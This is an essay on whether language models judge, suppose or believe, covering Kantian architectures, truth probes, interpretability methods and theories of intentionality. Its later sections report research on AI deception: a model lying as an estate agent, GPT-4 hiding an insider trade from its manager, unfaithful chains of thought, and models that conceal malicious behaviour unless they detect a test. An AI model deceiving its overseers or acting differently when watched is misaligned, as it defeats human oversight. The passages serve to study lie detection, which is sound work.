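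A simpler conclusion is that the output has none of these forms. Several sentences fit it because it lacks the structure that would decide between them. A classifier could still work by elimination, though, and the two sets of scores above are an example. Researchers could test for this by showing the classifier a chair. A network that recognised dogs only by ruling out cats and cars would label the chair a dog.

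Seo makes a more ambitious argument about modality, that softmax forces people to read every output as a judgment of possibility, even when the task concerns something necessary, such as a problem in logic. He extends this to language models, which use softmax to choose the next word. He grants that probability captures only part of possibility, because "we can draw a circle" is a judgment of possibility that involves no number.

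In a language model, however, the probabilities attach to words. A model might give "must" a probability of 0.99 in the sentence "it must be raining". The sentence expresses necessity, but the 0.99 is only the probability that "must" comes next. Similarly, a model can give "barks" a high probability after "if it is a dog, it" without any claim that there is a dog. We can therefore learn little from softmax about the modality of what a language model writes. Its sentences also mark quantity, quality and relation with words such as "some", "not" and "if", so Seo's other three difficulties apply mainly to classifiers.

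### The missing unity

Vollet (2024), in *Inferential Limits of Machine's Intelligence*, argues that present machines lack the unity of apperception. He begins with the philosopher Michael Dummett's notion of *harmony*, a fit between the grounds for a statement and its consequences. For example, someone who has established both A and B may assert "A and B", and may infer from it only what A and B support. Vollet thinks machines can learn such patterns. He adds that if success is the only test, nobody can observe a difference between machines' inferences and ours.

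Vollet locates the difference between people and machines in how people understand what they infer. For someone who judges in Kant's sense, a body's being heavy and its not being heavy exclude each other in the object, and are not just two signs that seldom occur together. Vollet says that people produce the unity in such a judgment spontaneously, whereas machines need people to program them in order to improve.

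Vollet sees no reason in principle why a machine could not do the same, but he admits that nobody knows what would take a machine from following instructions to being aware of their content. He also admits that it is unclear how introspection could identify the unity without making human thought the standard of intelligence. If successful behaviour can't show whether a machine has this unity, we need other evidence that present machines lack it, and Vollet relies on Kant's theory instead. His contrast with programming also fits trained networks badly, since nobody writes their weights.

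Scholars disagree about whether a machine could have apperception. In a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's collection *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Tobias Schlicht contrasts two readings of Kant. Andrew Brook takes Kant to describe the mind by its functions and to leave open what carries them out, so on his reading a machine could in principle have the same functions. Henry Allison replies that information processing, however elaborate, leaves out the self-conscious character of cognition. His objection would apply to any machine that only processes information, even one that passed every behavioural test.

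### Richard Evans's Kantian architecture

Every network has some form before it receives any data, because its architecture determines which relations it can compute. An essay published by e-flux (2026) describes this as partly Kantian. In *The Apperception Engine*, the computer scientist Richard Evans (2022) builds in far more structure. He treats the first half of the *Critique of Pure Reason* as the specification for a program that makes sense of unlabelled sensor readings.

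For Evans, predicting the next reading is not enough. The program has to explain the readings as the effects of objects that persist and change according to general laws. It works with two levels of representation:

- An *intuition* represents one particular thing or attribute, such as this jumper or this jumper's dirtiness. The program joins intuitions into *determinations*, such as this dirtiness belonging to this jumper.
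- A *judgment* joins concepts, as in "some jumper is dirty", and the intuitions fall under those concepts.

Evans compares a determination to seeing a jumper's dirtiness and a judgment to believing that the jumper is dirty. Only the judgment can be true or false. He quotes Kant's remark that the senses do not err "because they do not judge at all".

In this architecture, intuitions don't indicate which is the object and which is the attribute, or which state came first. The program may settle these questions only by finding suitable judgments. It may assign an attribute to an object only if a judgment such as "some jumper is dirty" supports it. It may place one state after another only under a causal rule, and may treat two states as incompatible only under a judgment that things of that kind are one or the other. Every concept must also appear in at least one such either-or judgment.

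Suppose a lamp's sensor reads on, off, on, off. A predictor could learn to expect "on" next. Evans's conditions also require a rule that a lit lamp goes out, another that an unlit lamp comes on, and a judgment that every lamp is either on or off. The program searches for a set of rules that explains the readings and meets the conditions, and it may invent unobserved objects if that helps. Evans reports that it can find readable theories from very little data. He left out Kant's condition on simultaneous events.

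This comes much closer to judgment than a classifier's label does. A rule can appear with the same content in a candidate theory that the program discards and in the theory it adopts, but it determines how the program orders its perceptions only in the adopted theory. This difference is a workable counterpart of Frege's distinction between a thought and the acknowledgement of its truth. The program can also adopt the rule "if the lamp is on, it goes out" without asserting that the lamp is on.

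Whether the program has experience is a separate question. Compston (2024) takes Evans to claim that an AI built this way could be, in some essential respects, a person like us. Evans does adopt the strong reading on which experience simply is unified intuition. Allison would object that this leaves out self-consciousness, but the architecture can be a good model of judgment even if Allison is right about experience. Evans's readings of Kant are also open to dispute. He requires the program to have found a causal rule before it can represent one event as following another, but Béatrice Longuenesse thinks a person only has to be committed to looking for one.

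### Which objections apply to language models?

Most objections from structure concern classifiers. A standard classifier cannot reject all its labels, has no if-clause in which "dog" could occur unasserted, and draws no conclusions from its answer. Language models, however, write conditionals and denials, give reasons, and take back an answer when somebody points out a contradiction. Reid's point about testimony applies here, so this behaviour doesn't prove that they judge. Researchers have to look for internal signs of truth and falsity to find out whether a model distinguishes what it takes to be true from what it merely writes.

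The objections from apperception and responsibility apply to all current networks. Behavioural experiments would not help test Allison's version. Brandom's is easier to apply, because a system can be better or worse at keeping its commitments consistent. Language models can do this within one conversation, but they may start the next with no record of what they said.

It is also hard to say whose commitments they would be. Suppose two copies of one model run at the same time, and one calls an animal a fox while the other calls it a rabbit. If the judge is the set of weights that both copies share, it has contradicted itself and should withdraw one answer. If each conversation has its own judge, the two judges disagree, as two people might. Kant could assume that a person's judgments belong to one subject, but for a language model someone would first have to show what that subject is.

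## Is there evidence of judgments inside language models?

When a language model writes "this is a dog", it may or may not take this to be true. To find out, researchers have to look for more in its activations than the concept of a dog. Chalmers distinguishes *conceptual interpretability*, which identifies the concepts a system is using, from *propositional interpretability*, which identifies its propositional attitudes. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole proposition would not reveal the system's attitude to it. A system that represents an earthquake in a city might believe that it has happened, have it as a goal, or suppose it to work out what would follow.

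Chalmers also separates belief from judgment. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while she is asleep, but she judges it only when the thought is active. He places a network's standing beliefs in its weights and its active judgments in its activations. His long-term aim is a *thought log*, a running list of a system's attitudes. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment, with a degree of belief of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He thinks existing methods make some progress towards this, but none is both broad and reliable.

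### States with the content of a proposition

Some of the clearest evidence for propositions inside models comes from the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs on 64 squares and turn over the discs they trap. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, such as F5, D6, C3, without describing the rules or the board, and it learned to give legal moves high probabilities. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* recounts, the researchers then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes had an error rate of 1.7 per cent, or about one square per board.

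A powerful enough probe could have worked out the board from the moves by itself, so the researchers also altered the network's activations. When they changed a pattern that represented a black disc on e4 into one that represented a white disc there, the network's moves changed to fit the new position.

This is good evidence that the network represents propositions, such as that there is a black disc on e4, because the state joins a colour to a square and the network uses the combination. But a human player also imagines the board as it would be after a move, and she distinguishes that possible board from the actual one. The experiment doesn't show whether the network makes any such distinction. If it uses the content "black on e4" in only one way, calling this a judgment adds little to calling it a representation.

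Belinda Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with short texts about a miniature world. After a sentence such as "The key is in the chest", their probes could often detect from the activations whether the chest contained the key. As with the Othello network, each proposition needed its own probe, and the researchers had to know the right answers to train it. A world of 100 people and 50 countries would have 5,000 possible propositions about who lives where.

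Feng and colleagues (2024) reduced this number with *propositional probes*, which build on the tags that bind people to places. Chalmers describes the method, which works in four steps:

1. A probe for names finds the people in the text, for example Greg and Alice.
2. A probe for countries finds the countries, for example Italy and Peru.
3. A probe for binding compares the names and countries within the part of activation space that holds the tags.
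4. The method combines each matching pair into a proposition, such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

Suppose each tag has only two numbers, with Greg at (1, 0), Alice at (0, 1), Italy at (0.9, 0.1) and Peru at (0.2, 0.8). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 0.9 for Greg with Italy and 0.2 for Greg with Peru. For Alice the results are 0.1 and 0.8, so the method pairs Greg with Italy and Alice with Peru. This way, the probes have to recognise 150 people and countries instead of 5,000 combinations.

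However, the researchers supplied the relation "lives in" themselves. If a text said that Greg has never lived in Italy, and the model still gave Greg and Italy the same tag, the method would output the opposite of what the text says. This is the same problem as with "kill" and "humans". Williams and colleagues say it is an open question how representations of objects and properties combine into representations of facts.

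### Editing a fact

Meng and colleagues (2022) looked for facts that a model had stored during training. They used a method called *causal tracing* on GPT-J, an open language model:

1. They gave the model "The Eiffel Tower is in", to which it answered "Paris", and recorded its activations.
2. They ran it again with the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" corrupted, so that it no longer answered "Paris".
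3. In the corrupted run, they restored the original activations at different layers to see which ones brought "Paris" back.

Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 90 per cent in the first run and 10 per cent in the second, and restoring one activation raises it to 70 per cent. Restoring that activation has recovered (70 − 10)/(90 − 10), or three quarters, of the probability that the corruption removed. Unsurprisingly, the activations just before the answer mattered most. Next were certain activations in a middle layer, which suggested that this layer was crucial to representing the fact.

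The researchers then adjusted the layer's weights until the model answered "Rome". The edited model also gave related answers that nobody had trained it to give. For example, it advised people who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome. These related answers are more impressive than the changed answer because they follow from the false proposition that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

But many other consequences were missing. The prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not lead to "the Eiffel Tower", and the method treated "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. Chalmers concludes that the method does not reveal a robust representation of the concepts or the proposition. It also targets a standing disposition in the weights, not an active judgment. And a model that had merely come to expect texts to place the tower in Rome might give the same travel advice, since such texts would recommend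 it.

### Probes for truth

The methods described so far identify what a state is about. To find assent, researchers need a state that tracks whether the model takes a statement to be true, whatever its subject. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) gave a model true and false statements, recorded its activations, and trained a small network that used them to tell the two kinds apart with high accuracy. Burns and colleagues (2022) worked without labels marking which statements were true. They used pairs of contradictory statements and looked for a direction in the model's activations that gave the two statements consistent probabilities of being true, so that if one was 0.9 the other was about 0.1.

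Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed that both methods fail to generalise in very basic ways. They tested LLaMA-30B (see their summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*). Azaria and Mitchell's statements included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none contained a negation. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when the statements contained "not", even though the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

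A probe might respond the same way to a statement and its negation if it detected whether the words usually go together, as "Paris" and "France" do with or without "not". For Brentano, accepting and rejecting are opposites, so when someone negates a statement the model accepts, acceptance should change to rejection. The state these probes found did not reliably change in this way.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why. They collected statements on six topics, including 1,496 about which country a city is in, and made a negated version of each. They then recorded the activations of LLaMA3-8B, a small model from Meta, at the last token of every statement. They approximated each activation vector a by

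a ≈ μ + τg + τps

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g is a general truth direction. The vector s is also related to truth, but in the opposite direction for negated statements.

For example, let μ = (0, 0), g = (1, 0) and s = (0, 1). A probe trained only on affirmative statements would find the direction (1, 1), because that separates true from false best among them:

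| Statement | Activation | Reading along (1, 1) | Reading along g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal is in India (true) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Bhopal is in Peru (false) | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Bhopal is not in Peru (true) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Bhopal is not in India (false) | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

The probe for affirmative statements separates the first two perfectly but can't separate the last two at all. A probe trained on both kinds of statement can find g, which works for all four.

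In the real activations, a true statement had a higher reading along g than a false one in about 98 per cent of comparisons. The direction also separated true from false for statements joined by "and" or "or" and for German translations, though the researchers had used neither to find it. They found similar pairs of directions in models from the Gemma, LLaMA2 and Mistral families.

### Detecting lies in a story

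Bürger and colleagues next tested whether a detector based on g could recognise lies. They gave LLaMA3-8B two versions of 26 role-playing scenarios, one with a reason to lie and one without, and generated four replies to each version. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who badly needs to sell a house with hidden termites. When a buyer asks about insects, the agent denies knowing of any problem.

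One of the researchers sorted the 208 replies by hand and found 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. The detector, which was trained only on simple factual statements, classified 93.8 per cent of these correctly. An ordinary linear probe classified 79 per cent correctly, though it had been slightly more accurate than the new detector on unseen topics, at 94.6 against 93.9 per cent.

These results suggest that a model's activations carry more than what it is writing. The model wrote that there were no termites while its activations resembled those for false statements. Similarly, a person who lies says something she judges to be false.

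However, the house is fictional. A person reading the scenario would suppose that it had termites without judging that it did. The detector classifies the agent's denial as false because it is false *in the story*. It also classifies "Bhopal is in Peru" as false, which is false in fact. The direction g may therefore register whether a statement fits all the information the model has from training and the prompt. That would make g a good guide to what the model is treating as true, but it would not distinguish judging from supposing.

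Bürger and colleagues also did not alter the two directions to see how the model's output changed, which they leave to future work. Only about half of the replies were clear enough to count, and all came from a small model. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) is about spurious correlations and failures on role-play, two further problems for such detectors.

A true statement can also mislead. The estate agent might truthfully say that the last buyer never complained about insects. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) studied three open models and found that some reliably deceive in this way. A perfect truth probe would classify the agent's remark as true, so probing the remark alone would not show whether the model accepts what the buyer is meant to conclude from it.

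### Four standards for belief

After their negative results, the same two philosophers set out what a successful search would have to find. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for a representation to count as belief-like:

- *Accuracy* means that the representation is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
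- *Coherence* means that it obeys logic well enough, covers combinations of sentences, and stays the same when someone rephrases a sentence.
- *Uniformity* means that researchers can read it in the same way whatever the subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- *Use* means that the model draws on it, in a way suited to belief, when it works out what to write.

A model can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. The first requirement corresponds to Harding's condition of information, and the last to her condition of use. Her condition of misrepresentation adds nothing here, because anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly.

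Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the language model because the usual ways of measuring belief don't suit it. Researchers can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by offering her a dollar if the one she chooses happens. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. But researchers can examine and change every activation in a model, which they cannot do with a brain.

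A probe's accuracy is easy to test, but a probe can be accurate without detecting truth itself. Researchers have to use statements whose truth is settled, and many other properties coincide with truth on settled matters. A probe might have found *true and easy to check online*, or *accepted by most Westerners*. Adding negated sentences to the data rules out one alternative explanation, but not these.

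Researchers can test coherence even when they don't know the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. But coherence isn't enough to identify belief either. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that *true at some possible world* is also a coherent property. For example, a reader can keep track of what is true in a consistent novel without believing any of it.

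The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein cite an experiment by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction of truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Bürger and colleagues' general direction works for both kinds of statement. But when they removed both of their directions from the activations, they could still separate true from false statements about cities, so the model also has features that correlate with truth only on that topic. Uniformity seems to matter more for measuring belief than for having it. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement, and accept that a model that tracked truth in different ways on different topics would in some sense have beliefs.

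Use is the requirement most relevant to judgment, but it is hard to test. Suppose a model is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a walk in the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. Researchers then shift its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using the representation as a belief. But the change in behaviour that would show use depends on the model's goal. A model with the goal of deceiving someone also needs true beliefs, so correcting one of them could make it better at deceiving.

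A representation that met all four standards on plain statements of fact might still not be a judgment in the strict sense, because a supposition could meet them too. Suppositions can be coherent, and someone who supposes that it is raining uses the supposition to reach conclusions. Researchers could use the same method to read suppositions on every subject. The accuracy standard would exclude false suppositions, but only if the tests included some. The standards are reasonable for Herrmann and Levinstein's purpose, which was to find something worth treating as belief. To find judgments, researchers would also have to test cases where a model reasons from something it does not accept.

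### Thinking of something while writing something else

If language models make judgments, they should also be able to have something in mind without affirming it. In 2025, researchers asked models to think of a word while writing an unrelated sentence. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed this kind of task further in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

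They read the activations with a new method, the *Jacobian lens*, which produces a list of words:

1. For one layer, they calculate how a small change in the activations would change the model's final vector, both at the same position in the text and at later ones.
2. They average these effects over 1,000 texts, which gives a matrix J.
3. To read an activation vector h, they multiply it by J, rescale the result, and apply the model's usual last step, which turns a final vector into scores for words.

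The highest-scoring words are those that h would, on average, make the model more likely to output at some point. Averaging over many texts matters because a word the model could output in a suitable context isn't necessarily one it is about to output.

In one test, the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about an old painting that hung crookedly on a wall. They applied the lens in the middle of "crookedly". "Orange" was the top word across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared. In the last few layers, the top word became "edly", which Claude had to write next. When the researchers told Claude to evaluate 3² − 2 instead, "nine" and then "seven" came up in the later layers.

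Over many trials, the target almost never appeared when the researchers gave the model no instruction. When they told the model to think about the target, it appeared in a substantial share of trials, and more often in larger models. When they told the model to ignore the target, it appeared less often, but still more often than with no instruction. People have the same trouble when told not to think of a white bear.

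The orange is a good candidate for a mere presentation. Claude did not write the word or need it for the copying task, and nothing suggests that it took any claim about oranges to be true. But mentioning a concept could make it appear almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. So some of what looks like holding a thought in mind may be an after-effect of reading the word.

The lens also provides only a list of words, so it is a method for finding concepts in Chalmers's sense. During the sum, "answer" and "equals" appeared alongside "seven", but the list does not show how the words are related. It would look the same whether the model was representing that the answer equals seven or that it does not.

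### Unspoken steps in reasoning

Interventions gave stronger results. Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and "spider" appeared in its middle layers although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component of the activations with an "ant" component, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 prompts that required an unspoken step like this, such swaps changed the answer as intended in 70 per cent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

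Swapping the intermediate word "spider" took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer 8, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth. The model therefore seems to identify the animal first and then use the result to find the number of legs. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" component already contains some of the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that a model can use information without using it in this form. They gave Claude eight short passages in different languages and replaced, for example, "Spanish" with "French" in the activations. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

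Brandom distinguishes a label that merely has effects from a description that has consequences. The information that guides the next Spanish word is like a label, because it produces suitable behaviour on one task, as the bend in a thermostat's strip does. The component that the researchers exchanged is more like a description, because the model can use it as a premise for several conclusions, about authors, greetings or currencies. Judgments serve as premises in this way, but so do suppositions. A person who supposed for the sake of argument that a Spanish passage was French would also name Hugo and, if asked, continue the passage in Spanish.

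The exchanges often failed. When the researchers replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in 16 kinds of question, the right new answer came first in only 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. The lens also works only for concepts that correspond to a single token. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the findings by comparing them with what people can consciously access. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences, and a state could function as a judgment whether or not the model has any.

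### What written reasoning adds

Many current models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. These steps are sentences, so they have structure that a list of words lacks. They can also mark attitudes, as when a model writes "suppose x is even" to introduce a supposition and later "so x must be odd" to state a conclusion. Chalmers notes that such chains could in the best case serve as a log of the model's thoughts that needs no further interpretation.

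A model's private notes have sometimes shown what it concealed in its answers. Bürger and colleagues recount an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, made a profitable trade on an insider tip and then told its manager that it had relied on market analysis. The model had written in its private notes that it was best to keep to this story and not admit to acting on the tip.

The difficulty is that the written steps may not be *faithful* to the process that produced the answer. Chalmers cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023), which suggest that models often give false reasons for what they say. Those experiments predate OpenAI's o1 (2024), which generates a chain of thought before every answer. They show that chains of thought can be unfaithful, but not how often this happens in newer models.

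A chain of thought may also leave out part of a model's reasoning, even if what it includes is accurate. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49 without writing any steps, while the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. In safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the activations of models that had written nothing about being tested.

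Researchers can test whether a model uses a written step by changing it. Suppose a model solves the sum above by writing "4 + 17 = 21" first, and a researcher replaces 21 with 20 before letting it continue. If the model arrives at 47, it used the written step. If it still arrives at 49 without comment, it had another way to get the answer and didn't rely fully on the step. It might also notice the mistake and correct it, which would be better evidence of judgment than either of the other results. A step can pass this test and still be a supposition, but the surrounding sentence will usually show whether it is a supposition or a judgment.

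### Judging, supposing and predicting

An experiment that tested for judgment would keep the content constant and vary only the model's stance towards it. For example, the model could be given three short texts. The first reports that the key is in the chest. In the second, someone says "Suppose the key is in the chest". In the third, Ann thinks the key is in the chest, but it is in the drawer. A method that finds which items belong together might produce "key in chest" for all three, but a state of assent should accompany that content only in the first.

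Changing such a state should also change the model's answers in the right way. If researchers added only this state while the model processed the second text, the model should tell someone who needs the key to look in the chest, instead of saying that it doesn't know where the key is. If they removed the state while the model processed the first text, the model should stop sending people to the chest but still be able to say what would follow if the key were there. This would match Frege's requirement that a thought have the same content whether or not anyone asserts it. The state would also need to have the same effect for claims about capitals and sums, because otherwise it might only record where keys are.

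Separating a judgment of truth from a prediction of what a writer would say needs a different test, because people usually write what they think is true. One such test is a diary by someone who believes that the earth is flat. A good model will predict that the diary calls the earth flat. If its activations still mark that sentence as false, they carry something besides the prediction. The termite scenario is a case of this kind, so it is better evidence than many more facts about cities. A popular mistake would be a harder test, because the most common sentence on the subject is false. A state that followed popular opinion would mark the mistake as true even in a model that could work out the right answer.

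Some sceptics think no such test is needed, because a language model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system succeeds. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, and tracking the truth helped them do so. Representing what is true might similarly help a model predict text. The reply is sound, but it shows only that being trained to predict text doesn't rule out making judgments.

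The closest evidence of a difference between accepting and pretending is again in Gurnee and colleagues' paper. When Claude played a character other than itself, the lens picked up signs that its replies were fictional. When the researchers removed the representations of being in a test, models sometimes showed malicious behaviour that they had otherwise concealed. Those models apparently behaved differently depending on whether they treated a situation as real. But "fictional" might be just another concept that the model applies to the text, like "French" or "rhyming". To show that applying it amounts to withholding assent, researchers would have to remove the representation while the model processed a story about a key in a chest, and see whether the model then sent someone to look there.

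## What makes a network's states about things in the world?

A model can take it to be true that the key is in the chest only if it has a state that is about a key and a chest. A language model learns from text, so its states might only be about words. The general problem of how anything physical can be about anything else is much older than language models, and modern discussion of it starts with Brentano.

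Brentano claimed that every mental act is directed at an object. Someone who loves, fears or judges must love, fear or judge something. He thought that this feature distinguishes the mental from the physical. The object need not exist. A child can fear a dragon, although she can only stand next to something that exists. A thought also presents its object in a particular way. People once thought about the morning star and the evening star without knowing that both were Venus. A physical theory of intentionality must account for both facts, and for thoughts that are wrong.

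### Original and derived intentionality

Words and maps are also about things, although they have no minds. The philosopher John Searle explained this by distinguishing two kinds of intentionality. The word "dog" is about dogs only because English speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*. A person's thought about a dog has *original* intentionality, because it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Searle treated remarks such as "my lawn is thirsty" as a separate case, in which people talk as if something had intentionality when it has none.

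A classifier's output "dog" has at least derived intentionality, because engineers chose the label. It is harder to say whether any state inside a network would be about dogs even if nobody had labelled or interpreted it.

In 1980 Searle argued that a computer could not get original intentionality just by running a program. He imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese characters, and the rules tell him which characters to send back, based only on their shapes. To the people outside, the sheets contain questions and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese.

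According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and would still understand nothing. Defenders of the reply think that a second system could then exist inside him, with states that are not his own. Searle found this absurd, but his argument doesn't rule it out. The man might be unable to report those states, just as people can't report most of what their brains are doing.

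In the *brain simulator reply*, the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied that a man could do the same with water pipes and valves without anything understanding Chinese. He held that a simulation reproduces the pattern of the brain's activity but not its causal powers, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. The *other minds reply* is that we credit other people with understanding from their behaviour. Searle thought this missed the point, because he was asking what we attribute to people, not how we know they have it.

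The *robot reply* is the most relevant to intentionality. Its proponents put the computer inside a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbols are causally connected to what they stand for. Searle answered that the camera would only send the man more symbols. He also thought that the proponents conceded his main point, since they add something beyond the program. But the man's ignorance of a connection doesn't show that the connection fails to give the symbols meaning. Theories of content are attempts to specify which connections give symbols meaning.

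Some philosophers don't accept that causal connections could be enough for representation, because they think it is basic or depends on conscious experience. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein set these views aside in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* and consider theories that explain representation in terms of physical processes.

### Dogs, pictures of dogs and the word "dog"

A model trained on text and pictures might have a state, D, that is active for photographs of dogs and for the word "dog". If the model were connected to a camera, D would also be active when a dog walked past. D might be about dogs, about anything shaped like a dog, or about certain patterns of pixels and tokens. It might also be about the mixed class of dogs, pictures of dogs and the word "dog", in which case D's response to a picture of a dog would never be an error. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*,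 because "dog or picture or word" fits D's causes better than "dog" does.

Harding avoided the problem by stipulating a task for the network. Without a stipulation, something about the network or its history has to determine what D is about. Williams and colleagues suggest looking at the inputs, the outputs, the training examples, and the state's relations to other states.

A picture that activates D doesn't always cause a mistake. Someone who sees a drawing of a dog and thinks about dogs isn't mistaken unless she thinks a dog is in the room. So whether D is wrong depends partly on whether its role in the model is to indicate that a dog is present or just to keep track of a topic.

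### Causes and information

On the simplest causal theory, a state is about whatever causes it. This works for photographs. Goldstein and Levinstein note that a photograph of one identical twin is of her and not her sister, although it looks equally like both. But on this theory, D is about everything that activates it, so D could never be wrong.

Fodor tried to solve this by looking at which causes depend on others. Both a zebra and a painted mule can make someone think of a zebra, but the mule does so only because zebras do. If zebras stopped doing this, painted mules would stop too, but not the other way around. Fodor called this *asymmetric dependence* and concluded that the thought is about zebras.

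Fodor's test seems to imply, awkwardly, that an image classifier's dog state is about photographs of dogs rather than dogs themselves. Dogs affect the network only through photographs, so if photographs of dogs stopped activating the state, dogs could not activate it either. One could reply that the network responds to these photographs only because its training photographs were of real dogs. But that is a fact about the network's history, and Fodor wanted the present dependence of one cause on another to settle what a state is about.

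Human vision has a similar problem, because dogs affect people's eyes only through patterns of light. A common answer is that no single pattern is necessary. A person can see the dog from behind, hear it bark or feel its fur, and the dog is what these routes have in common. Similarly, D responds to both photographs and words, so it is less likely to be about pixels or letters, since neither is present in both. But the *topic* of dogs is also common to both, and so far nothing shows that D is about the animals rather than the topic.

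On an informational theory, what a state is about depends on what it carries information about, but this criterion alone tends to favour the state's nearest cause. Suppose that a dog is present half the time, that the text mentions a dog 90 per cent of the time when one is present and 10 per cent of the time when none is, and that a network's state D matches the text 95 per cent of the time. D then matches the presence of a dog 86 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05). On the measure Harding uses, D carries about 0.71 bits about the text but only 0.42 bits about the dog. If dogs affect D only through text, D can never carry more information about dogs than about text. A theory on which D is about whatever it carries most information about would therefore never select the dog over the text.

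Still, text connects a language model with dogs. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the causal connection can be indirect, because animals cause people to write about them and the writing causes the model's activations. They add that a state can represent something that neither causes it nor results from it. For example, a barometer's reading can represent a storm because a fall in air pressure causes both.

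This is a good answer to the claim that text can't carry information about dogs. But it doesn't explain why D would be about dogs rather than the writers' beliefs or the word "dog", which are part of the same chain.

### The octopus and the postage stamp

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the islander asks how to build a coconut catapult, it can't give a useful answer because it doesn't know what coconuts or catapults are.

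This includes a prediction about behaviour, which has not held up. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, pointed out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. They therefore considered a stronger version of the thought experiment, in which the islanders never notice the octopus. Even then, the octopus's answers might mean something only to the people who read them.

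Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller assume meaning depends on reference. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. They also know what a postage stamp is, although a stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or exist only online. Nobody has considered all these possible stamps, so the meaning of "postage stamp" can't come from a list of them. Piantadosi and Hill think it comes mainly from how the idea relates to paying, letters and delivery. This is a *conceptual role* theory, on which a state's content depends on its relations to other states.

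An image classifier does badly on this theory because its "dog" state has few relations to other ideas, while a text-only model does much better. In an experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, Musker and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-4 stories about makeshift objects and asked whether each counted as, for example, a mop. A problem with the object's structure or use lowered GPT-4's ratings more than a problem with the reason it was made, which matches a theory of how people apply such words.

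The main difficulty is that different things can stand in the same relations. A network could represent north as (0, 1), east as (1, 0), south as (0, −1) and west as (−1, 0). Neighbouring directions are then about 1.41 apart and opposite ones are 2 apart. Rotating the arrangement by 90 degrees leaves every distance the same, so the distances can't determine which state is about north.

Goldstein and Levinstein report that Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1, with a few examples of how to describe its position. Examples of northerly and easterly positions were enough for the model to name southerly and westerly ones. It could also adapt when the researchers rotated the grids. This suggests that the model already encoded how directions relate to each other and needed only a few examples to establish which was which. But the grids were text, so the examples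 connected words to numbers, not to directions on the ground.

The same applies to maps of the earth. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) used probes to recover the locations of cities and landmarks from the activations of Llama-2 models, which had learned only from text. The recovered locations closely matched real geography, which shows that the activations contain a map. But the researchers trained the probes on real coordinates, so the probes' success doesn't explain what makes that map a map of the earth.

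Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and accept that the octopus lacks other parts, such as knowledge of what coconuts look like. Treating reference as optional is reasonable for "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", but harder to accept for "dog", because a state that no dog could make wrong is not clearly about dogs.

### What training selects for

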